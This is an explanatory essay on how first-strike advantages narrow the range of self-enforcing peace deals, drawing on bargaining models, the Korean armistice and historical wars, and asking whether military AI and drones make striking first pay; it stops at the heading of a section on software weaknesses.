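# First-mover advantage in AI-era war and its effect on peace talks, armistices and the assessment of outcomes

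## How negotiation ends wars

Artificial intelligence (AI) may increase the advantage of attacking first by letting an attacker find targets, plan strikes and steer weapons faster than a defender can respond. This raises the question of whether enemies can still negotiate an end to their wars. A large share of wars have ended by agreement. Min's *Words of War* (2025), a study of two centuries of wars between states, found that two-thirds ended through a negotiated agreement. *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, cites a similar figure, with 60 percent of all wars ending in some form of compromise.

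### War as costly bargaining

The standard explanation treats war as a kind of bargaining in which both sides suffer losses until they agree. Its best-known form comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Fearon argued that whatever division of land or influence a war produces, the two sides could have agreed on it beforehand and avoided the deaths and expense of fighting. To explain a war, one therefore has to show not only that a state expected to gain from it but also why the two sides missed a deal that would have left both better off.

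Suppose that sides A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory, and that the whole of it is worth 1 to each side. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p* and B wins everything with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting reduces the value of the outcome by *c* for A and by *d* for B, in the same units as the stake. On average, war is worth *p* − *c* to A and 1 − *p* − *d* to B. A prefers any share above *p* − *c* to fighting, and B would rather concede any share below *p* + *d* than fight. The shares between those two points make up the bargaining range, the settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

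If two sides, A and B, each have a 0.5 chance of winning a war, and fighting costs each of them 0.15 of the stake, war is worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 to each. B will let A have as much as 0.65 rather than fight, so both sides prefer any deal that gives A between 0.35 and 0.65. The width of that range, 0.30, is the sum of the two costs. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.7, the range shifts in A's favor, to between 0.55 and 0.85. It stays just as wide because, in this simple version, the room for a deal depends only on the costs of fighting.

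In the model, peace is also possible when a state prefers war to the status quo. Suppose A holds only 0.2 of the territory and would rather fight, since war is worth 0.35 to it. If B understands this, it does far better by conceding slightly more than 0.35, which leaves it with almost 0.65, than by fighting, which leaves it with 0.35 on average. The same reasoning applies once fighting begins, because every further month of war brings losses that a deal today would avoid.

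Fearon showed that such a range always exists under three assumptions. The first is that both sides know there is a true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. The second is that leaders do not prefer risk, so they like half the stake at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. The third is that the sides can divide the stake finely enough for some division to fall inside the range. The third looks the weakest, because two princes cannot share a throne, and a quarrel over who should take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian war. Fearon answered that states can usually pay each other or trade one issue against another, and that when they do not, the obstacle is more often domestic politics than the nature of the stake.

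### Why bargaining fails

States may fight even when a range of acceptable deals exists. Fearon's two main explanations are private information, which can keep states from finding a deal, and commitment problems, which can keep them from relying on one.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. It can lead both sides to expect too much. If each side in the example above puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, each insists on at least 0.55 of the stake. The two demands add up to 1.10, so no division satisfies both.

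Two sides that agree about their relative strength can still go to war if one does not know how much the other is willing to suffer. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.5 and its own cost 0.15, as before, but A thinks it equally likely that fighting would cost B 0.05 or 0.30. A can demand 0.55, which B will accept in either case, or 0.80, which B will accept only if its costs are high. If B refuses, war follows, which is worth 0.35 to A. The larger demand brings A more on average (0.575), so a government that maximizes its expected payoff will make it and accept a 50 percent chance of war. B cannot prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, because it would say so even if they were high.

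The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows why states do not simply share what they know. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and through 1903 they refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence on Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own untested army. If the Russians had known this too, they might have offered more. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not reveal its war plan to prove its strength without ruining the plan.

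Fearon doubted that hidden military strength is often the main cause of war. If it were, leaders in a crisis should lower their estimate of their own chances of winning when the enemy refuses to back down. He knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way, though leaders often change their minds about an enemy's resolve.

A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides are fully informed. Both would gain from a deal, but at least one of them could not be trusted to keep it. Fearon suggested the Winter War as a possible example, though he noted that private information caused trouble there too. In 1939, before the war began, the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Losing the islands would have harmed Finland far less than a war. The Finns still refused, largely because they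 expected Stalin to use the stronger position to demand more, and he had no way to commit himself not to.

The two explanations have different remedies. Better information can make a deal possible when the sides have failed to agree because they lacked it. A deal that one side will later want to break needs an outside enforcer, or terms that leave a side worse off if it breaks the deal. A first-strike advantage is the increase in a side's chance of winning when it attacks first instead of waiting for the enemy to attack. It creates the second kind of problem because it gives each side a reason to break any agreement they have made.

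### Talks, ceasefires, armistices and treaties

Peace talks are negotiations between enemies about ending a war, often held while fighting continues. A ceasefire is an agreed halt to fighting, often temporary and without a political settlement. An armistice is a formal military agreement that ends active hostilities, usually with demarcation lines, rules and monitoring, but leaves the political dispute open. A peace treaty legally ends the war and sets terms for the political questions. In *Ripeness revisited*, the negotiation scholar William Zartman (2007) similarly distinguishes the minimum that enemies can agree on to suspend the violence from a formula that deals with the conflict itself.

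Talks in the Korean War led to an armistice but never to a treaty. They opened in July 1951, about a year after the war began. Neither side mounted a sustained offensive for most of the next two years, but the fighting stayed heavy. The United States, which led the United Nations forces as the Unified Command, gave the Security Council a history of the negotiations (Unified Command, 1953). The history is openly partisan and blames the Communist side for nearly every delay, but its outline of the issues is useful.

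The delegates to the Korean armistice talks argued first over the agenda, then over where to draw the line between the armies and who should inspect the truce. They argued longest over prisoners of war. The Communist side wanted all of them back, by force if necessary, and the United Nations side refused to return anyone against their will. Full talks stopped over this in October 1952 and did not resume until late April 1953. In June, with a deal close, South Korean officials let some 27,000 prisoners escape, and the Communist side demanded assurances that South Korea would respect an armistice. The United Nations Command gave these assurances but said it would not use force to make its ally comply.

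The armistice line in Korea gave both armies a reason to keep fighting. In November 1951 the delegates marked it along the existing front, on condition that they signed an armistice within thirty days. They missed the deadline, so the line would instead follow the front on the day of the armistice. In mid-July 1953 the Communist armies launched their biggest attack in more than two years, and their delegates then had the line redrawn to take account of it.

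The two chief delegates signed the Korean armistice on 27 July 1953. Gunfire was audible during the twelve-minute ceremony, and Min records that the two men left without speaking to each other. Hostilities stopped twelve hours later. The commanders described their terms as "purely military in character", to hold "until a final peaceful settlement is achieved". In paragraph 60, they recommended that governments meet within three months to negotiate that settlement. A conference in Geneva in 1954 produced no peace treaty.

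An armistice was once only a pause, much like a truce. Blank and Richemond-Barak recount in *From Treaties to Tweets* (2024) that, beginning with the armistice of the First World War, states came to treat it as the end of hostilities, after which neither party had the right to resume them. International law has never required states to end a war by treaty or in any other set form, and many wars now peter out. The paper cites data in which 51 percent of recent conflicts ended with neither a negotiated settlement nor a decisive victory, up from about 32 percent between 1946 and 1989. That is hard to reconcile with the 60 percent that CSIS gives for compromise, unless the two counts cover different wars or "compromise" includes ceasefires and other partial deals.

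### Four assumptions about how wars end

Much of the thinking about how to end a war rests on four assumptions, which come from different people and do not form a single theory.

One explanation for why enemies negotiate is that they become ready to talk when they reach a stalemate that hurts them both. Zartman calls this "ripeness". In *Ripeness* (Zartman 2000), a conflict is ripe when both sides believe that they cannot escalate to victory, find the deadlock painful, and see some possibility of a negotiated way out. The parties themselves must feel stuck, whatever outsiders think. Zartman regards ripeness as necessary but not sufficient for serious negotiations to begin, and he does not claim that it guarantees their success. One of his examples comes from southern Africa, where the American diplomat Chester Crocker spent years trying to arrange the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola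 and South African troops from Namibia. Crocker thought the conflict had ripened in the second half of 1987, as both sides escalated. By the middle of 1988 their battles had ended in a draw.

A second assumption is that talks let the two sides trade information and concessions, and so look for a settlement inside the bargaining range, at little risk to either. Min attributes this view to much of the scholarship on wartime diplomacy and disputes it. On the conventional view, the war pauses while the delegates talk and, if they fail, resumes with each side's prospects unchanged. Zartman's account also depends on exchange, because it holds that talks make no progress unless each side senses that the other will reciprocate its concessions.

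People who design truces, more than theorists, assume that a halt in the fighting leaves neither side much more exposed than before and that each side can see if the other cheats. CSIS researchers writing about Ukraine count outside monitoring and verification among the things that help an agreement last, partly because Russia might otherwise use a pause to rebuild and rearm.

Under the Korean armistice, each army drew back two kilometres from the line, leaving a buffer zone between them. Neither side could bring in additional troops or weapons, though each could rotate up to 35,000 soldiers a month and replace worn-out equipment piece for piece. Soldiers and equipment had to pass through named ports, where inspectors from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia kept watch. The terms had gaps from the start because the Communist side accepted only limited inspection and the United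 Nations side gave up its demand for limits on military airfields. Unified Command thought the best protection, more than inspection, was the enemy's knowledge that a new attack would meet a prompt response. On the day of the signing, the sixteen governments with forces in Korea declared that they would fight again if the enemy attacked again.

The last assumption is that both sides learn from fighting who is stronger, so their expectations converge. It follows from the historian Geoffrey Blainey's argument, which Fearon quotes, that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. If disagreement starts wars, battles that remove it should help to end them. CSIS researchers make much the same argument. Min rejects the conventional view of talks but accepts that when battles make the likely course of a war plain, the two sides come to agree on which settlements are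 possible. In the earlier example, each side put its own chance of winning at 0.7, and no deal could satisfy both. If a year of fighting lowers A's estimate to 0.6 and B's to 0.55, they are still too optimistic, since their estimates add up to more than 1. But A will now settle for 0.45 and B for 0.40, so any share for A between 0.45 and 0.60 will satisfy both.

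## What counts as a first-mover advantage, and how it narrows the room for agreement

A first-mover advantage is any gain from acting before a rival does, whether by attacking, fielding a new weapon or developing one. Writers on war often use one phrase for all three, and they also confuse them with the idea that military technology favors attack over defense, whoever starts the war. The differences matter for bargaining because only some of these advantages give a state a reason to break a deal it has just made.

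### Attacking, fielding and developing first

First-strike advantage, the gain from attacking first, is large when weapons can destroy other weapons that have not yet moved. The strategist Thomas Schelling gave an example in his book *Arms and Influence*, excerpted at length in Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026). If one airplane can destroy 45 others on an airfield, catching the enemy's aircraft on the ground can be decisive, while having more aircraft is only a modest advantage. Two sides with identical forces can both have a first-strike advantage, since each would do better by attacking first.

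A state that fields a weapon before its rivals shifts the balance of power, which is different from gaining an advantage by attacking first. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) uses tanks to explain the difference. On the conventional view, tanks favoured the offence in the 1930s, but few military leaders outside Germany realized it. Yet once both NATO and the Warsaw Pact knew how to use tanks, many analysts thought the defence had the upper hand between them. Fearon asks whether Germany, with its new methods, would have done just as well if it had waited for others to attack. If so, tanks made Germany stronger without giving it a reason to attack first. As in the earlier example, that shifts the range of acceptable deals without narrowing it.

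A development lead means having more capable AI than a rival for a time, whether or not anyone attacks. A lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position would be a decisive strategic advantage. Schelling considered a nuclear version of the problem, in which both sides had given up their nuclear weapons. The side that believed it could rebuild a few dozen megatons first would expect to dominate the other. Each would then have a motive to attack the other's nuclear facilities, and Schelling thought ordinary explosives, commandos or saboteurs might be enough.

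The offence-defence balance is the relative value of attacking and defending, given the available technology and geography. For example, a wide stretch of water between two countries favours the defence. But weapons that make it easy to advance do not always give an advantage to the side that attacks first, because the victim may be able to counter-attack with the same weapons a week later. Fearon noted that when an attack needs fewer troops to succeed, attacking becomes more valuable relative to defending if the attacker can get a head start in mobilizing. Without that head start, both armies may find it easy to take ground, but neither may gain by starting the war.

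States can also move first without attacking. In *Causes of War*, a survey of formal theories, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) discuss the fait accompli, in which a state occupies disputed land and makes it too damaging for itself to withdraw. The rival must then accept the loss or fight. In the 1750s the French and British governments sent expeditions into the Ohio River Valley and built forts there to claim it. On one historian's account neither wanted a war, but their forces clashed and neither could back down. In the model that Baliga and Sjöström describe, each attempt to commit succeeds with probability *q*, and both sides try if the burden of trying is low enough. War follows if both succeed, which has probability *q*². If *q* is 0.5, the risk is 25 percent. In one version of the model, war becomes more likely as it becomes more damaging, because a rival will concede more to avoid it and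 that makes trying to commit more attractive.

### Pre-emptive and preventive war

A government starts a pre-emptive war because it thinks an enemy attack is imminent and that striking first will give it an advantage. It starts a preventive war because it expects the balance of power to shift against it. Only pre-emption depends on a real or perceived first-strike advantage, so a rival's growing lead in AI could motivate a preventive war even if neither side would gain by surprise.

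Pre-emptive and preventive motives are hard to separate in practice because governments seldom have conclusive evidence that an enemy is about to attack. *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) quotes a United States Department of Defense definition that counts an attack as pre-emptive only if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that an enemy attack is imminent.

Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 is the usual example of pre-emption. In the weeks before it, Egypt had moved its army into Sinai, ordered United Nations peacekeepers to leave and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On the first morning, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground, so the first-strike advantage was real. Historians still argue about whether an Egyptian attack was imminent. Israel also had a reason not to wait, whatever Egypt was planning. Schelling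 had pointed out a year before the war that Israel's army consisted largely of reservists, too many to keep mobilized for long. Once Israel had called them up, it had to choose between striking before the enemy's forces were ready and waiting to see whether both sides could stand down. A government that expects to be weaker in a month has a preventive motive, even if only its own readiness is declining. The war was probably pre-emptive, with some prevention mixed in.

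Japan began a preventive war when it attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, though the attack looks pre-emptive because it was a surprise strike on a fleet in harbor. The United States was not about to attack Japan, but it had cut off Japan's oil that summer and was building a much larger navy. Japan went to war then because its leaders expected their position to get worse with every month of delay. The first-strike advantage helps to explain why they began with a surprise attack.

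### The gunslingers

Fearon illustrated the danger of a first-strike advantage with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight. Leaving each other alone would be a good bargain for both, but without a sheriff they may not be able to rely on it, because neither can convincingly promise to pass up a chance to shoot the other from behind.

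Repeated dealings often make cooperation possible because someone who cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. This does not help the gunslingers, because a man who wrongly trusts the other may be killed before he can punish him.

States face the gunslingers' problem only when a state has better odds of winning if it attacks than if it defends. Fearon distinguished this meaning of "offensive advantage" from two others. In the second, the odds are the same but the war does less harm to the attacker. In the third, military technology makes total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely.

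### The condition for a self-enforcing peace

An agreement is self-enforcing if each side keeps it without an outside enforcer, because breaking it would leave that side worse off. In the earlier model of A and B, with costs of war *c* and *d*, *pf* is A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and *ps* is A's chance of winning if B strikes first.

Peace lasts only if neither side wants to attack. Each side compares its share under peace with what it could expect from attacking, not from defending, because it can choose to attack but cannot choose to be attacked. If A attacks, it can expect *pf* − *c*, so it will keep the peace only if its share is at least that large. If B attacks, it wins with probability 1 − *ps* and can expect 1 − *ps* − *d*, so it will keep the peace only if A's share is at most *ps* + *d*.

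The self-enforcing deals are those that give A a share between *pf* − *c* and *ps* + *d*. The width of that range is (*c* + *d*) − (*pf* − *ps*), or the total cost of the war minus the first-strike advantage. When *pf* − *ps* exceeds *c* + *d*, no division of the stake is self-enforcing. The limits below assume costs of 0.15 for each side.

| A's chance if A strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Least that A will accept | Most that B will let A have | Self-enforcing shares for A |
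|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.65 |

With no first-strike advantage, the bargaining range is the same as in the basic model. When *pf* is 0.6 and *ps* is 0.4, only a tenth of the stake is left to bargain over. When they are 0.7 and 0.3, A will accept no less than 0.55 of the stake, and B will concede no more than 0.45.

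In the last row, only A gains by striking first. B's chance of winning is 0.5 whether it attacks first or both attack together. Peace is still possible, but A must get more than half of the stake, because a smaller share would tempt it to attack. So a first-mover advantage may only get one side better terms if the other side lacks it, but if both have an advantage of that size, there may be no terms they would both accept. The model can't be used to determine whether AI changes *pf* and *ps*, or for which side, because that depends on the weapons.

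Two sides in the third row can still gain from a deal. Powell points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that deals both sides prefer to war always exist as long as war is destructive. Suppose A and B split the stake equally. Each gets 0.5, whereas a war in which both attack at once is worth 0.35 to each. But if A attacks while B keeps the deal, A can expect 0.55 and B only 0.15. B can do the same to A. Each therefore does better by attacking, whatever it expects the other to do, so both attack and get 0.35 each.

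Powell also explains why the deal breaks down. If A makes an offer instead of attacking, B gets a chance to strike first, and A's chance of winning can fall from 0.7 to 0.3 while B considers the offer. A first-strike advantage therefore works like a sudden shift in power, which is the mechanism Powell uses to explain preventive war.

### Cheaper attacks and more extreme wars

Attacking has sometimes been cheaper than defending because an army abroad could live off other people's land. Just before his war with Spain in 1667, Louis XIV remarked that sending his army into Spanish territory would be more convenient than feeding it at his subjects' expense. Suppose that A and B each have a 0.5 chance of winning, whoever attacks first, and that attacking costs only 0.05 of the stake. A will accept any share above 0.45, and B will concede up to 0.55. This range is narrower than when attacking cost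 0.15, but as long as attacking costs each side something, some division will leave both unwilling to attack, so there is no commitment problem.

A new weapon that only increases the harm a side suffers when defending need not narrow the range of agreements both sides would accept. Fearon gives the example of weapons that do more damage to the cities and countryside where the fighting takes place. They make fighting on enemy soil relatively more attractive, so by the usual definition they favor the offence. But they do not make attacking more valuable than before, and they may even make war less likely by increasing the total harm it does.

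More extreme outcomes can also make war less likely if leaders dislike risk. Suppose that each leader values a share of territory at its square root, so that early gains matter more than later ones and half the territory is worth about 0.71. In a limited war, each side has an even chance of ending up with three-quarters or one-quarter of the territory, which is worth 0.68 on average. In a total war, each has an even chance of all or nothing, which is worth only 0.50, although the expected amount of territory is the same. If fighting does damage worth 0.15 to each side, A would accept as little as 0.28 of the territory to avoid the limited war and as little as 0.12 to avoid the total one. The range of shares for A that both sides would accept grows from 0.28–0.72 to 0.12–0.88.

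Fearon thought that something like this had happened in Europe. He compared the years from 1648 to 1789 with those from 1815 to 1914, taking long wars of attrition with few decisive battles as a sign of a strong defence, and short, decisive wars as a sign of a strong offence. By this measure the offence was stronger in the later period, yet wars were less frequent and, on average, less bloody. In the earlier period a ruler could fight on the edges of his territory with little fear of losing his throne. After Napoleon and the mass army, war more often put the regime at risk.

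The comparison is suggestive, but much else changed in Europe between the two periods. Fearon acknowledged that his measure also counts weapons that make outcomes more extreme without favoring attackers. Governments may also have responded to the danger, for instance by keeping their armies small because they knew what a mass army could do. Two of Fearon's other findings support the usual view that a strong defense favors peace. States that share a border have been much more likely to fight each other than states farther apart, and the major powers have been at peace with each other since nuclear weapons appeared.

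### Reciprocal fear

A first-strike advantage can be dangerous even when a self-enforcing deal exists. Take the second row of the table, where *pf* is 0.6 and *ps* is 0.4, and suppose that A and B have split the stake equally. If both keep the peace, each has 0.5. A side that attacks alone can expect 0.45, and its victim 0.25. If both attack, each can expect 0.35. A therefore does better to keep the peace if B does, but to attack if B is going to attack. If A is unsure, it should attack when it thinks the chance of an attack by B is more than one in three. If *pf* were 0.64 and *ps* 0.36, a narrow range of self-enforcing deals would still exist, but a chance of about 7 percent would be enough to make attacking the better choice.

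B can make the same calculation about A. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined the idea that these fears compound. A worries that B will attack, B worries about what that fear will lead A to do, and a small initial probability of attack grows through what he called a "multiplier" effect. He asked whether this could happen to two players who calculated correctly and understood their predicament.

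Fearon found it far-fetched that two states would fail to keep the peace if coordination were their only problem. Each side wants to keep the peace if the other does, so a little communication should be enough. He also cited an earlier paper in which Powell argued that rational adversaries would not fall into Schelling's spiral.

Baliga and Sjöström show how fear can spread when neither side knows what kind of opponent it faces. In their model, each government has some reluctance to attack, known only to itself, apart from the losses war would bring. Most governments are "security-seekers", which prefer peace but would attack if they expected the other side to. A few are so little reluctant that they would attack anyone. The least reluctant security-seekers attack because they fear meeting one of these hawks. That gives more reluctant governments a reason to attack as well, and so on.

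The third row of the table, with *pf* at 0.7 and *ps* at 0.3, can illustrate this. Suppose a government's private cost of attacking is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.19 of the stake. The 26 percent of governments with a cost below 0.05 are hawks, which attack whatever they expect the other side to do. Once the others take this into account, attacking becomes worthwhile for 47 percent of all governments. The same reasoning then raises the share to 63 percent, then 76, 87 and 95, until every government attacks. All of them would have preferred peace to a war in which both sides attack. In other versions of the model, hawks can be far rarer and the result is the same.

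This partly answers Fearon, because talking helps less when a hawk would say the same things as a security-seeker. The result assumes that governments are quite uncertain about each other and that none is so reluctant to attack that it would hold back even when it expected an attack. A government can also show that it is peaceful by visibly not mobilizing, but a hawk will take advantage of this, so in the model some governments take the risk only if hawks are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that signals and talks can reduce the danger, but that in general only a binding treaty removes it.

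Schelling proposed reducing the reward for going first. He argued that the European armies of 1914 depended on railway timetables that were hard to stop once started, and that a country's preparations for war looked to its enemies like the start of an attack. Missiles in hardened silos or hidden submarines reduce the pressure to go first, because a government that knows its forces will survive an attack can take time to check an ambiguous warning. Its enemy knows this and has less reason to panic. Schelling wrote that both sides can safely follow the rule "When in doubt, wait" if they both have such forces.

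### How often first-strike advantages cause wars

Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage had ever been large enough to rule out every peaceful deal. The hardest case for this claim was July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the benefits of striking first. But he found no sign that they thought war was inevitable regardless of diplomacy. Such a belief would have been odd, since they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. The military advantage of going first became a concern only late in the crisis, and even then leaders had to weigh it against the political disadvantages of appearing to be the aggressor.

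Political losses of this kind can make a deal possible in the model. In the third row of the table, no deal is safe. If starting the war lowered either side's payoff by another 0.05, for example through the loss of allies, A would accept as little as 0.50 and B would concede as much as 0.50, so an equal split would just hold.

Others think fear played a larger part in 1914. Baliga and Sjöström quote the strategist Fred Iklé, who thought the powers rushed to mobilize and attack mainly because each feared that waiting would let the enemy strike a decisive blow. They also note the historian Fritz Fischer's argument that Germany wanted to expand, which, if right, would mean that fear of attack explains less.

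In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined a longer period and found only three pre-emptive wars among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack in 1967. Even three may be too many, because the 1914 case is disputed and the 1967 case is mixed.

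Lindley counted pre-emptive and preventive wars together and got a much larger number. His best estimate was that they made up 29 percent of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, or about 23 wars, with a range of 19 to 33 percent. He counted a war when a state that was content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. His data did not record how imminent the threat was, so he could not separate pre-emption from prevention. Comparing his figure with Reiter's count of three pre-emptive wars suggests that prevention has been a much more common motive, although the two counts use different methods. Fearon had the same impression, and quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

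Reiter's count is good evidence that states do not often go to war purely from fear of a surprise attack, but it is weaker evidence that first-strike advantages do not matter. Governments that understand the danger may spend heavily to protect their forces or act cautiously in a crisis, and the wars they avoid do not appear in the data. A first-strike advantage can also contribute to a war that historians attribute to something else.

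Fearon thought a first-mover advantage more plausibly contributes to war by narrowing the range of deals, which makes other obstacles more likely to prevent agreement. In the first row of the table, no deal can satisfy both sides if each overestimates its chance of winning by more than 0.15. In the second row, an error of just over 0.05 on each side is enough. A narrow range also makes it riskier to show resolve by, say, mobilizing troops. Fearon argued that leaders in 1914 believed the first-strike advantage was so large that relatively few such signals committed both sides to war.

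### Whether a stronger offence can improve outcomes

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue that a stronger offence makes war more likely but may still leave states better off. The usual conclusion is that the higher risk of war leaves them worse off. In the paper's model, two identical states decide how much to spend on arms and then whether to attack. The attacker is the side that strikes first, so an offensive advantage means better odds for that side. If war comes, the loser is eliminated, and the winner takes everything and never needs to arm again.

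When the defence is very strong, both states can deter an attack with few weapons, so peace costs them little. As the offence grows stronger, they must spend more to deter each other, and peace becomes less attractive. Eventually they cannot afford enough arms to deter an attack, and they fight. Up to this point, the model's results match the usual view.

Once the offence has the advantage and the states are at war, a further increase in that advantage makes them better off for two reasons. First, they spend less on arms, because additional weapons make less difference to the result. If equally armed sides have equal odds, an attacker that adds 10 percent more arms raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 52.4 percent. If the attacker already has a 90 percent chance, the same increase raises it only to about 90.8 percent. Second, wars end sooner, because an operation is more likely to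 be decisive. Welfare is therefore highest when the defence is very strong, lowest somewhere in the middle and higher again when the offence is very strong.

One example is Japan, where hundreds of small states fought for more than a century because no warlord could conquer and hold much territory. At the end of the sixteenth century, new weapons and better military organization made conquest easier. Three successive leaders unified the country, and more than 250 years of peace began in the early seventeenth century. But Hideyoshi, the second of them, also used the army that had unified Japan to invade Korea in 1592, starting a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

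The model gives no grounds for optimism about negotiation. A strong offence raises the states' combined payoff, counting the loser's losses, because the war is short and eliminates one of them. If both survived, the winner would have to keep spending on arms, and much of the benefit would be lost. The result also requires states to care enough about the present to hold back some resources from the war. If they care only about the long run, they spend everything on arms and a stronger offence brings no improvement. And if war is destructive enough, as it may be between two nuclear powers that can both retaliate, neither attacks, however strong the offence is.

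Bressler and colleagues regard a strong defence as the best case, and would prefer states to unite by agreement rather than by conquest. They also warn that leaders have often overestimated the strength of the offence. Austria-Hungary in Serbia in 1914, Germany in the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq in Iran in 1980 all expected quick victories and got long wars of attrition. A government that makes this mistake believes *pf* is higher than it is, so it may reject a deal that would have served it better than war.

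## Whether AI makes striking first pay in conventional and cyber war

The argument that AI increases first-strike advantage has four premises: AI finds and ranks targets faster than people can; cheap autonomous weapons let an attacker hit many of those targets at once; AI finds weaknesses in enemy software that are useful only until someone repairs them; and a defender that loses enough in the first hours cannot recover in time. The last premise matters most, because without it the other three are only improvements in fighting ability that would help defenders too. In the earlier model, AI increases first-strike advantage only if it widens the gap between *pf*, A's chance of winning if it strikes first, and *ps*, A's chance of winning if B strikes first.

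The political scientist Alex Weisiger of the University of Pennsylvania argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that the gap will stay small. Fearon, another political scientist, argues the same in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Both write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but Fearon uses the term loosely enough to cover everything from today's models to superintelligence.

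### Finding targets faster

The American military's main targeting system, Maven, uses computer vision to pick out possible targets in satellite images and radar data. It recommends targets and ranks courses of action, and an officer decides whether to strike. According to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, the head of US Central Command said that work that once took hours or days now takes seconds with AI. American forces made 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

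Speed raises an attacker's odds if it lets the attacker hit weapons before they can move or fire. Suppose each side has 100 missile launchers, and the side that shoots first can aim one missile at each enemy launcher. If each missile has a 30 percent chance of finding and destroying its target, the victim still has 70 launchers on average. If AI raises that chance to 80 percent, the victim has 20, and both sides have a strong reason to shoot first. But if the victim also has a convincing decoy for every launcher, the attacker will aim half of its missiles at decoys, on average, and 60 launchers will survive.

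Fearon's main real-world worry is that China might use better targeting to disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an invasion of Taiwan. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles without AI. His remedy is to put missiles on submarines, bombers and trucks that are hard to find, as nuclear powers do to make sure they can retaliate. He concedes that the defender needs time to do this, so a sudden improvement in Chinese targeting could still be dangerous.

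Decoys and movement also benefit from AI. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites Edward Geist's view that AI may improve deception more than detection and become a "fog of war machine". AI can also speed up targeting without making it accurate. In Gaza, Israel's Lavender system at one point flagged as many as 37,000 people as possible militants. Officers told reporters that they often spent about 20 seconds on each and checked only that the target was male.

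A clever enemy can also be unpredictable on purpose, which is Weisiger's main reason for thinking that even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Suppose an army can defend only one of two roads and chooses by tossing a coin. An attacker that has to commit before it sees the choice will meet the defenders half the time, however intelligent it is. Fearon similarly argues that no computer could predict the result when a general tosses the coin in private, because it would lack the necessary information.

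Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come, but the plan was still a huge risk. If French and British commanders had understood it sooner and moved forces toward the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the German army. AI might find the best available gamble, but taking it would still be risky. He adds that a newly deployed military AI would probably have blind spots, which a motivated enemy would look for.

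### Many cheap weapons at once

Drones mainly reduce the attacker's losses. A government that sends machines risks fewer of its own soldiers, and it can replace a cheap drone more easily than an aircraft and its pilot. In the earlier model, smaller losses for the attacker narrow the range of deals that both sides will keep but do not eliminate it.

Large numbers can also raise the attacker's odds by overwhelming a defence. A city that can stop 50 drones a night will stop all of a raid by 50 but only a quarter of a raid by 200. Autonomy makes large raids easier, because 200 ordinary drones need many pilots and radio links that the enemy can jam. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* describes a Ukrainian system, the TFL-1, that can continue to a human-chosen target after losing its data link. The swarms in use whose drones coordinate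 with each other still have only several to several dozen members, although in demonstrations one soldier has operated more than 200 drones.

Defenders can use cheap weapons too. Ukraine now uses interceptor drones against Russia's slower attack drones, and a counter-drone specialist quoted in GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* thinks this has helped put Russia at a net disadvantage in strike weapons for the first time in the war. Russia has turned to faster, jet-powered drones. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December 2026 that his forces intercept 80 percent of these, a lower rate than for the older drones (HotNews.ro's *Șeful armatei ucrainene, despre situația pe front* (2026)).

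Weisiger expects this pattern to continue. Any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, and two advanced armies have so much firepower that no system survives for long near the front. An army that relies on AI would therefore need a constant supply of new machines, and its factories' output would limit what it could do. Ukraine could build nearly five million drones in 2025.

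The best reply to Weisiger is that jammers, nets and interceptors took months to develop and spread, but an opening strike may take a night. Ukraine showed how much surprise can matter when it smuggled drones close to Russian bomber bases. New defences and replacement weapons therefore limit a first-strike advantage only if the victim survives long enough to use them.

### Software weaknesses that expire

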